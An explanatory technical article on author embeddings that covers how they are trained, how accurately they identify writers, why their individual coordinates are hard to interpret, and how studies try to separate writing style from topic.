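# Whether author embeddings can be interpreted, and what they encode about people

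## What an author embedding is and how it is trained

An author embedding, also often called a "user embedding" in the literature, is a list of numbers that represents a person. A model, usually trained to tell who wrote what, computes the list from the person's writing. People whose writing the model treats as similar get similar lists, and a computer can compare millions of these lists quickly.

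Older methods described a writer using features that somebody had picked, so every number had a meaning from the start. A specialist in stylometry, the measurement of writing style, might count commas or function words such as "of" and "the", and psychologists have long used LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into named categories. With an embedding, the model learns the features from the data instead of having them defined in advance, as Pan and Ding (2019) explain in their survey, *Social Media-based User Embedding*. This saves labour and often predicts better, but the resulting several hundred numbers have no names. Benton (2018), in *Learning Representations of Social Media Users*, still listed the interpretability of user embeddings as a direction for future research.

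### Vectors, coordinates and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, called coordinates. Two coordinates fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Author embeddings often have between 100 and 1,000 coordinates. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity. To get it, multiply the matching coordinates, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

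cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the products of their matching components add up to 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1 because they point the same way, and length doesn't affect the result. Vectors at a right angle have a similarity of 0, and opposite vectors have −1. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 beforehand, so the sum of products is already the cosine similarity.

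A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates that gives each author a score, so authors can be ranked along it. With the weights 0.8 and −0.6, the author at (3, 4) scores 0 and the author at (4, 3) scores 1.4. If an embedding encodes something like age, it may well do so along a direction like this rather than in a single coordinate.

### A table with one row per user

One way to get an author embedding is to keep a table with a row of numbers for each user and to adjust each row until it helps predict that user's words. Amir, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Context with User Embeddings for Sarcasm Detection in Social Media*, did this for Twitter, where the same sentence can be earnest from one person and mocking from another. Their method, user2vec, represents each word by a vector e and each user by a vector u. It takes a word i from a message by user j and a word l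 that does not occur in the message, and computes

loss = max(0, 1 − eᵢ·uⱼ + eₗ·uⱼ)

where the dot stands for the sum of products from before. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. If the written word scores 0.9 with the user's row and the other word scores 0.2, the loss is 0.3, and training shifts the row a little towards the first word and away from the second. The loss reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. Amir and colleagues drew the contrasting words according to their frequency across all users, so common words turned up most often. That choice pushes a row to record how a person's vocabulary departs from everybody's, which is more useful than recording that the person writes "the".

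An embedding table has no row for an author who was not in the training data, so someone has to fit a new row from that author's posts.

*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) updated the idea. Each person in the training set gets 128 trainable numbers. A small adapter network turns these into 24 vectors and places them in front of the prompt of a frozen language model (one whose weights stay fixed). Training adjusts the 128 numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the person's actual posts. With this objective alone, the adapter can learn one generic prefix for everybody. Cho and Cheong therefore added a term that requires a person's own numbers to predict their posts better than somebody else's numbers do. For people outside the training set, they trained a second network to estimate the 128 numbers from a set of posts, with an optional refinement that takes about 30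 seconds per person.

### An encoder trained on texts sorted by author

An encoder is a network that turns any text into a vector, including text by people who aren't in its training data. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) defines an authorship representation as a function from documents to a fixed space. The only supervision needed to train the encoder is a record of which texts share an author.

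A fairly direct way to make an author embedding is to train a network to identify the author of a text, then discard its classifier and keep the layer below as the embedding. *Author2Vec* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) did this with about 10,000 Reddit users. In a smaller trial with 3,000 users, the network identified the right author 74% of the time from posts it had not seen in training.

Most recent encoders use contrastive training instead, which pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. The triplet loss is the easiest form to follow. It takes an anchor text, another text by the same author and a text by someone else, and compares two distances d:

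loss = max(d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + margin, 0)

Suppose the same author's text is 0.6 away, the other author's text is 1.1 away, and the margin is 1. The loss is 0.6 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.5. Although the same author's text is already nearer, the loss stays above zero until the other author's text is at least 1.6 away.

Rocca and Yarkoni (2022), in *Language as a fingerprint*, trained an encoder with this loss and a margin of 1 on posts by 1.7 million Reddit users. (The formula in their paper swaps the two distances, which would reward the encoder for mixing authors up, but the accompanying text and accuracy measure have them right.) They then tested whether the encoder placed an anchor nearer to a post by the same author than to a post by someone else. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With one anchor post, the underlying language model was right 68% of the time before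 this training and 84% after. The trained encoder reached 93% when the anchor was an average over as many as ten posts.

One other author per comparison is a weak test, and larger systems mostly use a loss called InfoNCE, which sets the right match against many wrong ones at once:

L = −log( exp(s(a, p)/τ) / [exp(s(a, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(a, n)/τ)] )

Here a is the anchor, p is the positive, another text by the same author, and n runs over the negatives, the texts by other authors in the batch. The function s is the similarity of two vectors, usually their cosine. The fraction is the probability that the model would pick p from the batch as the anchor's match, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose the positive scores 0.80 and a single negative scores 0.78. With τ = 1, the model gives the positive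 a probability of 0.505, barely better than chance, and with τ = 0.01 it gives 0.88. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the anchor.

*Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (Kirby, 2026) compared six losses on the same small network, using a training set of 238,815 authors. InfoNCE performed best, with 75% accuracy on validation data, compared with 70% for a loss that handles pairs one by one. Two losses that keep a learned reference vector for each author stayed at chance, 50%.

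The best-known encoder of this kind is LUAR, from Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. Its input is a collection of documents by one author. During training the system

1. takes a random excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of up to 16 documents;
2. passes each excerpt through SBERT, a network that other researchers had trained to represent the meaning of sentences, and gets 768 numbers per excerpt;
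3. lets the excerpt vectors influence one another through an attention layer, then keeps the largest value in each coordinate;
4. maps the result to 512 numbers, the author embedding.

Each training batch holds two collections from each of 128 authors, so each anchor collection has one positive and 254 negatives. The temperature is 0.01. The strongest version was trained on comments by a million Reddit users, more than 300 million comments in all, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LUAR is trained on excerpts of at most 32 consecutive tokens, so it can readily learn an author's phrasing, punctuation and vocabulary but has little chance to learn how they build a long argument.

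### The internal states of a language model

The last method uses no authorship training. When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token. Averaging the hidden states over the tokens gives a vector for the document, and averaging the vectors of a person's documents gives a vector for the person.

This takes little extra work because the model already exists, but the field has not settled on which layer or token best represents a person, as Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*. In their comparison, the average over all tokens generally predicted people's moods and empathy better than the last token or the special summary token that some models provide. They also tried HaRT, a language model that carries a running "user state" from one text to the next.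 The user state was rarely the best representation of the person, contrary to their expectation, but averages over HaRT's tokens, which the user state had informed, did best overall.

In practice, systems combine these routes. Cho and Cheong feed LUAR vectors into the network that predicts a newcomer's 128 numbers, and LUAR itself starts from a language model. Anyone who receives an author embedding should therefore find out which texts went in, what each training stage rewarded and what averaging the system used, because each of these limits what the numbers can hold.

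### No label says what to store

None of these training objectives includes age, gender, health or any other attribute, by which we mean a fact about a person that can be checked against a label. A contrastive encoder gets authors' names or anonymous codes, and a signal about which texts belong together. Anything that helps tell authors apart lowers the loss, including a habit of double spaces, a favourite football club, a regional spelling, a chronic illness that the person keeps mentioning, or a fixed signature at the end of each post.

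Author embeddings are likely to encode personal attributes because these attributes help tell authors apart. A fact that splits the population in half rules out about half of the 254 wrong candidates in a LUAR batch, and twenty such facts, if independent, would be enough to tell a million people apart. Gender is roughly such a fact, so any trace of it in the wording can help the encoder distinguish authors. But training doesn't force the encoder to store any particular attribute. If spelling and topic already separate the authors in a batch, the loss is near zero, and a faint trace of something else can reduce it only slightly.

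Rocca and Yarkoni consider the lack of labels an advantage, since an encoder may pick up differences between people that demographics and personality tests do not cover. But Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that because training does not explicitly identify the features, it is hard to judge how far they depend on the website that supplied the text.

The standard tool for finding out what an embedding encodes is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict an attribute or a text feature from the frozen vector. If the probe succeeds on people who weren't in its training data, the information can be decoded from the vector. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) stress in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* that this does not show that the model uses the information.

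### What people use these vectors for

Author embeddings were originally meant for comparing authors. An investigator can use them to check whether two accounts belong to one person, or to rank known writers by their similarity to an anonymous letter. Moderators can look for banned users who have returned under a new name. Health researchers use the vectors as a compact summary of a person's posts when they have diagnoses for only a few hundred people, too few to train a large model from scratch. Pan and Ding's survey includes work on depression, substance use, personality and political leaning. Benton also lists recommendation, targeted advertising and measuring public opinion as uses.

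Researchers have recently begun to use author embeddings to personalise language models. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) learns a small embedding for each user and places it before the model's input, instead of a written profile or a long history of past messages. Researchers also use author embeddings to test whether such personalisation works. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses LUAR to measure how closely a model's imitation of a person matches that person's real blog posts.

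### How well encoders identify authors

The broadest recent benchmark is *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), which contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. In its main test, a model ranks 21,808 candidate documents by their similarity to each of 21,002 query documents. The best of 47 neural models placed a document by the right author in its top five for 25.8% of the queries. Random ranking would do so for fewer than one query in 2,000. Ranking by counts of three- to five-character strings, without a neural network, still reached 19.7%.

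The same benchmark also reports figures that sound far better, for the task of deciding whether two documents share an author. The best model has an AUC of 0.968, so it gives a random same-author pair a higher similarity than a random different-author pair 96.8% of the time. Its equal error rate is 7.6%, which means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it wrongly accepts 7.6% of different-author pairs and wrongly rejects the same share of same-author pairs. Both sets of figures are correct, but in a search through 21,808 candidates, a 7.6% false acceptance rate produces about 1,650 false matches per query. The pairwise figures are therefore the wrong ones for a vendor to quote for a search through a large population.

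The results varied widely by text length and genre. The best top-five rate was 18.7% for texts of ten tokens or fewer and 54.3% for texts above 500 tokens. It was 83.8% for research papers and only 8.8% for media reviews. Subject matter may explain part of that gap, since scientists tend to publish on the same few questions for years. Huang and colleagues warn that language, genre and length overlap in their data, so a difference between genres may partly reflect the source of the texts.

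AuthBench tested general-purpose models without further training, and none of the 47 is an encoder trained on authorship. Such encoders can do a good deal better, although the tasks differ too much for a straight comparison:

| Work | Encoder | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | best general-purpose model | find the author's text among 21,808 documents | in the top five for 25.8% |
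| Rivera Soto and colleagues | LUAR, trained on Reddit | match an author's later Reddit comments | in the top eight for 65.6% |
| Rivera Soto and colleagues | the same | match Amazon reviewers, about 35,000 authors | in the top eight for 68.9% |
| Rivera Soto and colleagues | the same | match fan fiction writers, 16,456 authors | in the top eight for 41.6% |
| Kirby | ModernBERT, trained on fan fiction | decide whether two stories share an author | 98.4% correct |

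*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) found that LUAR outperformed the other neural models tested on Reddit and Amazon. LUAR also transfers to new websites better than versions of the same network trained on other data. When Rivera Soto and colleagues trained the network on Amazon reviews and tested it on Reddit, the top-eight rate was only 23.7%. They concluded that neural models do not in general capture universal features of authorship.

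The amount of text matters as much as the model. Kirby's encoder rose from 92.6% to 98.4% as its maximum input grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, though the longest settings also used larger training batches. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* reports that LUAR's AUC on blogs is 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five. An embedding of one short message is therefore much less reliable evidence of authorship than the headline scores suggest, whichever encoder is used.

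Identifying an author across genres remains hard, but results are improving. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned large language models to shortlist authors and then re-rank them. On two cross-genre benchmarks, this raised the rate at which the correct author appeared in the top eight by 22.3 and 34.4 percentage points over the previous best.

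Averaging a text's token vectors into a single author embedding can evidently lose much of the information that identifies the writer. Kulumba and colleagues compare encoders that use the same starting network, academic texts and InfoNCE loss but score pairs of passages differently. The encoder that averages all token vectors into one recovers 12% of the right passages in its top 20, while the one that compares passages token by token recovers 49%. An off-the-shelf search model with no authorship training recovers 17%, more than the averaging encoder.

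## Why a single coordinate rarely means anything

With most encoders, a single coordinate of an author embedding means little, because the training loss would have been exactly as low with different numbers in every column. For example, sorting authors by coordinate 37 and looking for what the people at the top share is unlikely to be useful.

### Rotating every author at once

A loss built on cosine similarity depends only on the angles between vectors. If we turn all the vectors together around the origin, the angles stay as they were, and so does the loss. Here are three authors in a plane, before and after a turn of 45 degrees:

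| Author | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| b | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.14, 0.99) |
| c | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

In both versions the cosine is 0.8 between a and b, 0.6 between b and c, and 0 between a and c. But the rotation changes the second coordinate from 0 for a and 1 for c to 0.71 for both. If we had labelled that coordinate "formality", the rotation would have given a and c the same formality score without changing anything the loss depends on.

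The information is still there, because multiplying the new coordinates by −0.71 and 0.71 and adding the results gives the authors their original scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. What was stored in a single coordinate is now stored in a direction that combines two, and a linear probe would find it equally easily in either version.

The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a rotation R preserves dot products: (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, use this to prove that rotating the vectors doesn't change any loss that relies only on pairwise similarities or distances, unless the designer adds some constraint. InfoNCE and the triplet loss are both of this kind. An encoder that ends in a linear layer can produce the rotated vectors if that layer's weights are rotated. With 512 coordinates, a rotation has 130,816 independent angles, and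 changing any of them leaves the loss the same. For this reason, *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* gives no meaning to a vector's coordinates, only to its relation to other vectors.

Wang and colleagues also applied column sorting to photographs. With an ordinary contrastive encoder, the images with the highest values on one coordinate showed unrelated things, such as deer and aeroplanes.

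### What can tie meaning to the coordinates

Training can favour particular coordinates even when the loss doesn't. An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. Developers train most large networks with an optimiser called Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's slopes have been. Suppose the slope is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. Leaving out the minus sign and the learning rate, plain gradient descent moves by (1, 0.1), while Adam's first step is (1, 1). If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the slope becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam steps (1, 1) again, but in the original coordinates that step is (1.41, 0). Changing only the axes has therefore changed Adam's step from the same point on the same loss.

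Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the effect with pairs of small transformers. The two copies computed the same function, but their attention weights differed by a rotation, and both were trained on the same data in the same order. Under gradient descent, the copies stayed together up to rounding error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, a product of weights that rotation cannot change differed by 56% between the copies. According to Singh's theory, the optimisers Muon and Shampoo behave like gradient descent in this respect, while RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor behave like Adam.

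This affects author embeddings averaged from a language model's hidden states. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied the vectors that pass between layers in a 200-million-parameter model. They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 3 for a bell curve and should be about 3 for the coordinates of a vector whose features lie in random directions. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. A random rotation brought the kurtosis back to almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the model's normalisation step and rounding error, which left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model with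 Adam and with gradient descent. The kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 3 with gradient descent.

A coordinate that stands out need not mean anything, though. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations built in between the layers, which removed the outliers from the vectors passing between them, and these models performed just as well. The outliers look like a side effect of training. They can still distort comparisons between people: if one coordinate out of 1,280 is 20 times as large as each of the others, it makes up 24% of the squared length, and the cosine largely follows it. None of these experiments used an author encoder, but the kurtosis test needs nothing except the vectors. (A high value shows that some coordinates are special, while a value of 3 doesn't quite prove that none are.)

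A designer can also tie features to coordinates on purpose. A sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For our three authors that sum is 3.4 before the rotation and 3.96 after it, so training would push toward the original axes. Wang and colleagues instead replace each negative number with zero at the encoder's output, which rules out the rotated version, where author c has a coordinate of −0.71. With this change, about 90% of the coordinates in their image experiments were zero for any one picture, and pictures that shared a high coordinate had much more in common.

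Their proof that the resulting features are unique, up to order and scale, requires at least one example that belongs purely to each hidden category. Here, those examples are authors a and c. Without them, b could be rotated slightly in either direction and stay positive. Real people probably don't provide such examples, since hardly anyone writes with only one trait. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) also reports that features common to many examples interfere with training, and concludes that the original method is not enough for perfect interpretability.

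User vectors trained against word vectors are different, because the word vectors can be used to interpret them. *Quantifying Mental Health from Social Media with Neural User Embeddings* (Amir, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of user2vec in which the word vectors are trained first and stay fixed while the user vectors are trained. If the vector for "match" is (0.9, 0.1) and the vector for "sonnet" is (0.1, 0.9), a user at (1, 0) scores 0.9 for "match" and 0.1 for "sonnet". Rotating only the user's vector by 45 degrees changes both scores to 0.71, so the loss changes. The coordinates still have no names, because nothing gave the word vectors' own coordinates a meaning, but anyone who has both the user vectors and the matching word vectors can list the words that a user's vector makes more likely.

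### What a second training run would reproduce

If the coordinates are arbitrary, do two training runs agree on anything? The technical term is identifiability: a representation is identifiable, up to some kind of transformation, if the data leave no other freedom. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a result of this kind for models that compute the probability of a match y for an input x as

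p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over the candidates y′. InfoNCE has this form, and so does the last layer of a model like GPT-2. Take two candidates and divide their probabilities. The sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x). If a second model gives the same probabilities, it must agree on this number for every pair of candidates. With 512 coordinates, 512 pairs whose differences point in sufficiently varied directions give 512 equations, and solving them yields f′(x) = A f(x), where A is one invertible matrix that serves for every input.

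Linear probes therefore carry over. If a weighted sum of coordinates predicts native language in one model, some weighted sum gives the same scores in the other. Cosines may change, because A can stretch the space. Tripling the first coordinate of our three authors raises the cosine between a and b from 0.8 to 0.97 and lowers the cosine between b and c from 0.6 to 0.24. Encoders that scale every vector to length 1 mostly avoid this problem, since a map that keeps a large and varied set of vectors at length 1 has to be a rotation or a reflection.

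The theorem assumes that the two models give exactly the same probabilities, which takes unlimited data and perfect training. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can have nearly the same output probabilities, by the usual measure, and still have quite different internal vectors. Still, when Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of image models, the best linear match between them improved with more data and larger networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers matched much better than earlier ones. The theorem doesn't cover those earlier layers, which many people average into author embeddings.

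Even if every training run produced the same coordinates, that wouldn't show what any of them means. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish getting the same representation on every run from recovering the factors that produced the data. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues concerns only the former. For example, two encoders trained on the same forum could both learn a direction that mixes being young with liking video games, because the two go together in that forum.

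Nelson and colleagues also show how to get more stable coordinates after training. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the scores are statistically independent, and under their assumptions only the order and signs of those directions remain undetermined. But age, occupation and interests are not independent of each other in any real population, so there's no particular reason for an independent component to match one of these attributes.

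### More features than coordinates

Writers differ in thousands of ways, so even with ideal axes, an embedding with a few hundred coordinates could not give each difference its own coordinate. A network can represent more features by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, which stored more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely present.

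Three features can fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. An author with only the first feature scores 1 along its direction and −0.5 along the other two, and setting negative scores to zero leaves only the first. An author with the first two features scores 0.5 on each, because each cancels half of the other. So the scheme works as long as features seldom occur together. Adding dimensions greatly reduces the interference. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.04, so thousands of features can share the space with little interference between any two.

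According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones share directions. In an author embedding, a trait that half the population has would then be easier to read than a rare illness, whose direction may also partly reflect many unrelated features. This is an inference from toy models, but it is a good reason to distrust one person's high score for a rare attribute.

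If superposition holds, the directions themselves may not be arbitrary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) models a text's vector as a sum of a few features from a very large stock. If enough combinations of features occur, the stock is unique in the sense that any other exact description needs more features in total, or at least twice as many for some texts. To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a much longer one with few non-zero entries, on two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched.

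These were embeddings of single texts. An average over a hundred posts contains a little of everything the person wrote about in them, so far more features are present at once, and the assumption that only a few are active is much harder to defend.

### Whether a person is one point

Averaging also assumes that a person's writing has one place in the space. When it doesn't, the average can be closer to another author than to anything the person wrote. Suppose somebody's work emails all sit at (1, 0) and their forum posts at (0, 1). Their average, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with any of those texts but 0.99 with author b from the first example.

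Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, tested how common this is with 40,000 authors, 10,000 each from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia. They represented each author by a mixture of Gaussians. A Gaussian is a cloud of points with a centre and a spread, and a mixture gives a document d by author a the probability density

p(d | a) = π₁N(d; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(d; μ_K, Σ_K)

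where each π is the share of the author's documents in one cloud, μ is its centre and Σ its spread. For each author they fitted mixtures of one to seven clouds to 50 documents, and kept the number that gave the highest probability to 25 others. That makes three million documents for fitting and selection, and about five million more served as a test. Every document had at least 100 words.

| Clouds | Share of authors |
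|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 2 | 33.8% |
| 3 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 5.6% |

One cloud was the best choice for only 21% of authors. Another 61% needed two to four, and 18% needed five or more. Almost as many authors needed seven as six, so some may have needed more than the upper limit allowed.

These numbers are not a reliable count of a person's writing styles, because a single cloud with a bent or lopsided shape can also take two Gaussians to fit. The count depends on the encoder too, since the weakest of the six document representations tested needed more clouds on average than the strongest. And a cloud may correspond to a topic or a community. When the test documents came from Reddit communities left out of the fitting, the correct author appeared in the top eight 68% of the time, against 75% with a random split. Much of the signal therefore carries over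 to new communities, but this doesn't show what the separate clouds represent.

For identifying authors, one cloud does nearly as well as several:

| Document vectors | One cloud | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| SADIRI, an encoder trained for matching across genres | 76% | 78% |
| PCM, a multilingual encoder | 65% | 69% |
| LUAR | 55% | 57% |
| StyleDistance, an encoder trained to ignore topic | 29% | 34% |

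The figures are the share of test documents with the right author in the top eight. Yadav and colleagues call the gains substantial, which seems too strong for two to five percentage points. A single centre is a reasonable summary for matching texts to people, but a poorer basis for describing a person, because the description may fit none of their writing.

To save computing time, they used Gaussians that treat the coordinates as unrelated within each cloud. For all six representations, this worked clearly worse on the raw vectors than after principal component analysis, a rotation that removes the correlations between coordinates. So the raw coordinates of these encoders evidently overlap a good deal in what they record.

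An author's position also changes over time. When Yadav and colleagues fitted the mixtures to an author's early documents, later ones became harder to recognise, and recognition dropped sharply within two years on Reddit and the mailing lists. The number of clouds stayed about the same, but their centres drifted. An author embedding therefore needs a date, and anyone comparing two people should use texts from the same period and, where possible, the same setting.

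### Questions that do have an answer

Questions about an author embedding should have answers that don't depend on how the axes happen to be oriented. The answer to whether coordinate 37 encodes age usually does depend on this, so it is better to ask whether any direction ranks authors by age, which a linear probe can test. Some attributes need several directions, which together span a subspace. For native language, one can measure how well a probe does with only the ten most useful directions, and how well it does after those ten are removed from every vector.

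Other questions concern distance, such as whether nurses are more common among an author's 50 nearest neighbours than among all authors. Others concern regions, such as whether a person's texts form one cluster or several, what the texts in each cluster have in common, and who else has texts there. Rotating the space doesn't change these answers, but stretching it can, so it matters whether the vectors had length 1 and whether the coordinates were rescaled afterwards.

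An easy way to check any such analysis is to multiply all the vectors by the same random rotation and run it again. If the result changes by more than rounding error and random variation from refitting can explain, it depended on the axes, and whoever reports it has to explain why those axes are special.

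## Separating writing style from topic and community

People tend to keep writing about the same topics in the same places. An encoder trained to tell authors apart can therefore succeed by recording that someone writes about sailing or posts in a particular forum, without recording anything about their style. If an author's 50 nearest neighbours are all sailors, the vectors may encode a shared style, a shared topic or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the similarity scores alone.

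Subject alone can reveal a lot about who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a test of this with the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and 34 recent papers in computational linguistics. Given five keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, the model named a real co-author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it did so for 76%. The last increase isn't due to style alone, because a full paper contains far more subject matter than its abstract.

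Even function words like "the" and "of" can vary with topic. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey updated in 2026, describes an experiment on two Greek newspaper writers in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Which writer used longer sentences also depended on whether they were writing about culture or politics. Using 22 measures chosen for topic neutrality, a classifier identified the topic only 49% of the time, about chance, but still identified the writer 93% of the time, compared with 96% using the full set. To show that it has isolated style, a study needs to show both that its measures don't predict topic and that they still distinguish writers.

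### Masking the content words

One test removes subject matter from the training texts and checks whether an encoder can still learn to identify authors. Researchers had already used such masking to identify authors across different kinds of text. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Andrew Wang, Cristina Aggazzotti and colleagues used it to find out how far LUAR relies on content. They blanked out words by part of speech, at three levels:

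| Level | Words removed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | Maria quietly fed the old dog in her garden |
| Xtra-Lite | names and other proper nouns | ___ quietly fed the old dog in her garden |
| Lite | all nouns | ___ quietly fed the old ___ in her ___ |
| Grande | nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs | ___ ___ ___ the ___ ___ in her ___ |

Grande removed 42% to 45% of all tokens, and Lite removed 15% to 19%. The team trained separate encoders on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and tested each on unmasked text from all three. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which ranks the candidates by similarity to each query and averages 1 divided by the right author's position over all queries. If the right author ranks first for one query and fourth for another, the MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

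The Lite encoders scored close to the unmasked ones and sometimes higher. The Grande encoders mostly did only a little worse, even though they lost nearly half the words. For encoders trained on fan fiction, removing only the proper nouns improved the score on all three sites. About 35% of the nouns in fan fiction are proper nouns, against 20% to 22% elsewhere, so an encoder trained there probably learns the names of characters and places at the expense of writing habits. Masking the words most distinctive of each document, whatever their part of speech, gave similar results, including on Chinese posts from the social network Weibo.

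A small drop shows that an encoder can identify authors with little help from content words, but not that an ordinary encoder does so. The masked and unmasked encoders are different networks, and one trained on text that includes nouns may well use them. A large drop would also have been ambiguous, because the masked encoders were tested on ordinary text without having been trained on it. The team also concedes that no masking removes all content (the "her" in the example survives every level) and that even the masked encoders probably encode a little topic information.

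### Paraphrasing the text

The opposite test keeps the meaning and changes the wording. The same team

1. took queries of 16 documents each and rewrote every sentence with an automatic paraphraser;
2. kept the eight documents whose paraphrases stayed closest in meaning, and the same eight in the original;
3. ranked the candidates again and compared the loss with that of SBERT, a network built to represent meaning.

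If a vector records subject, its score should hardly change. If it records manner, the score should collapse.

| Texts | Encoder | MRR, original | MRR, paraphrased | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | LUAR | 0.263 | 0.026 | 90% |
| Reddit | SBERT | 0.043 | 0.026 | 40% |
| Amazon | LUAR | 0.266 | 0.025 | 91% |
| Amazon | SBERT | 0.165 | 0.069 | 58% |
| Fan fiction | LUAR | 0.325 | 0.139 | 57% |
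| Fan fiction | SBERT | 0.203 | 0.167 | 18% |

LUAR depends on wording much more than SBERT does. The exception is fan fiction, where LUAR kept over 40% of its score after paraphrasing, which is consistent with the suspicion about characters' names. Bad paraphrases don't seem to explain the losses. By automatic measures, the paraphrases resembled pairs that human judges had accepted, and the fall in rank barely correlated with how much meaning a paraphrase preserved.

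However, a paraphraser replaces the author's style with its own. An encoder that relied equally on style and topic could also lose most of its score, because the new style would suggest a different author. The collapse in score after paraphrasing is therefore strong evidence that the encoder uses wording, but rather weak evidence that it ignores topic.

The team also compared versions of LUAR trained on about 100,000, one million and five million Reddit users. Paraphrasing lowered their MRR by 0.169, 0.237 and 0.261, which is 90%, 90% and 89% of their original scores. The team suggest that the better encoders owe their success partly to greater sensitivity to style, but the larger versions lost more only because they started with higher scores.

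In a last experiment, they tested the Reddit encoders on deciding whether texts shared a broad style, such as Shakespeare, song lyrics, the Bible or social media, and whether Reuters news stories shared a topic. LUAR did better on style and SBERT on topic, as expected if LUAR mostly encodes style. The absolute scores are less informative, because the Bible and social media also differ in subject. More surprisingly, of the three versions, the one trained on the fewest authors was best at broad styles and the one trained on the most was worst. This reverses their order at identifying individuals, so an encoder that is better at identifying a person isn't necessarily better at placing that person in a group.

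### Holding the topic constant

A more direct test uses comparison texts about the same topic, so topic no longer helps to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, applied this to both training and testing. They used 100 Reddit communities (subreddits) and drew the other author's text from anywhere in the data, from the same subreddit, or from the same conversation. The same-author pairs stayed the same throughout, and more than half of them came from a single subreddit. Two random authors shared one only 1% or 2% of the time, so with random comparisons "same subject" is an excellent clue to "same author". The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

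| Other author's text in training | Tested on random texts | Tested on same subreddit | Tested on same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| from anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The encoder trained without control has the best score in the first column, 0.79, but is close to useless in the last. Anyone choosing by the first column alone would pick the wrong encoder for almost any question about style.

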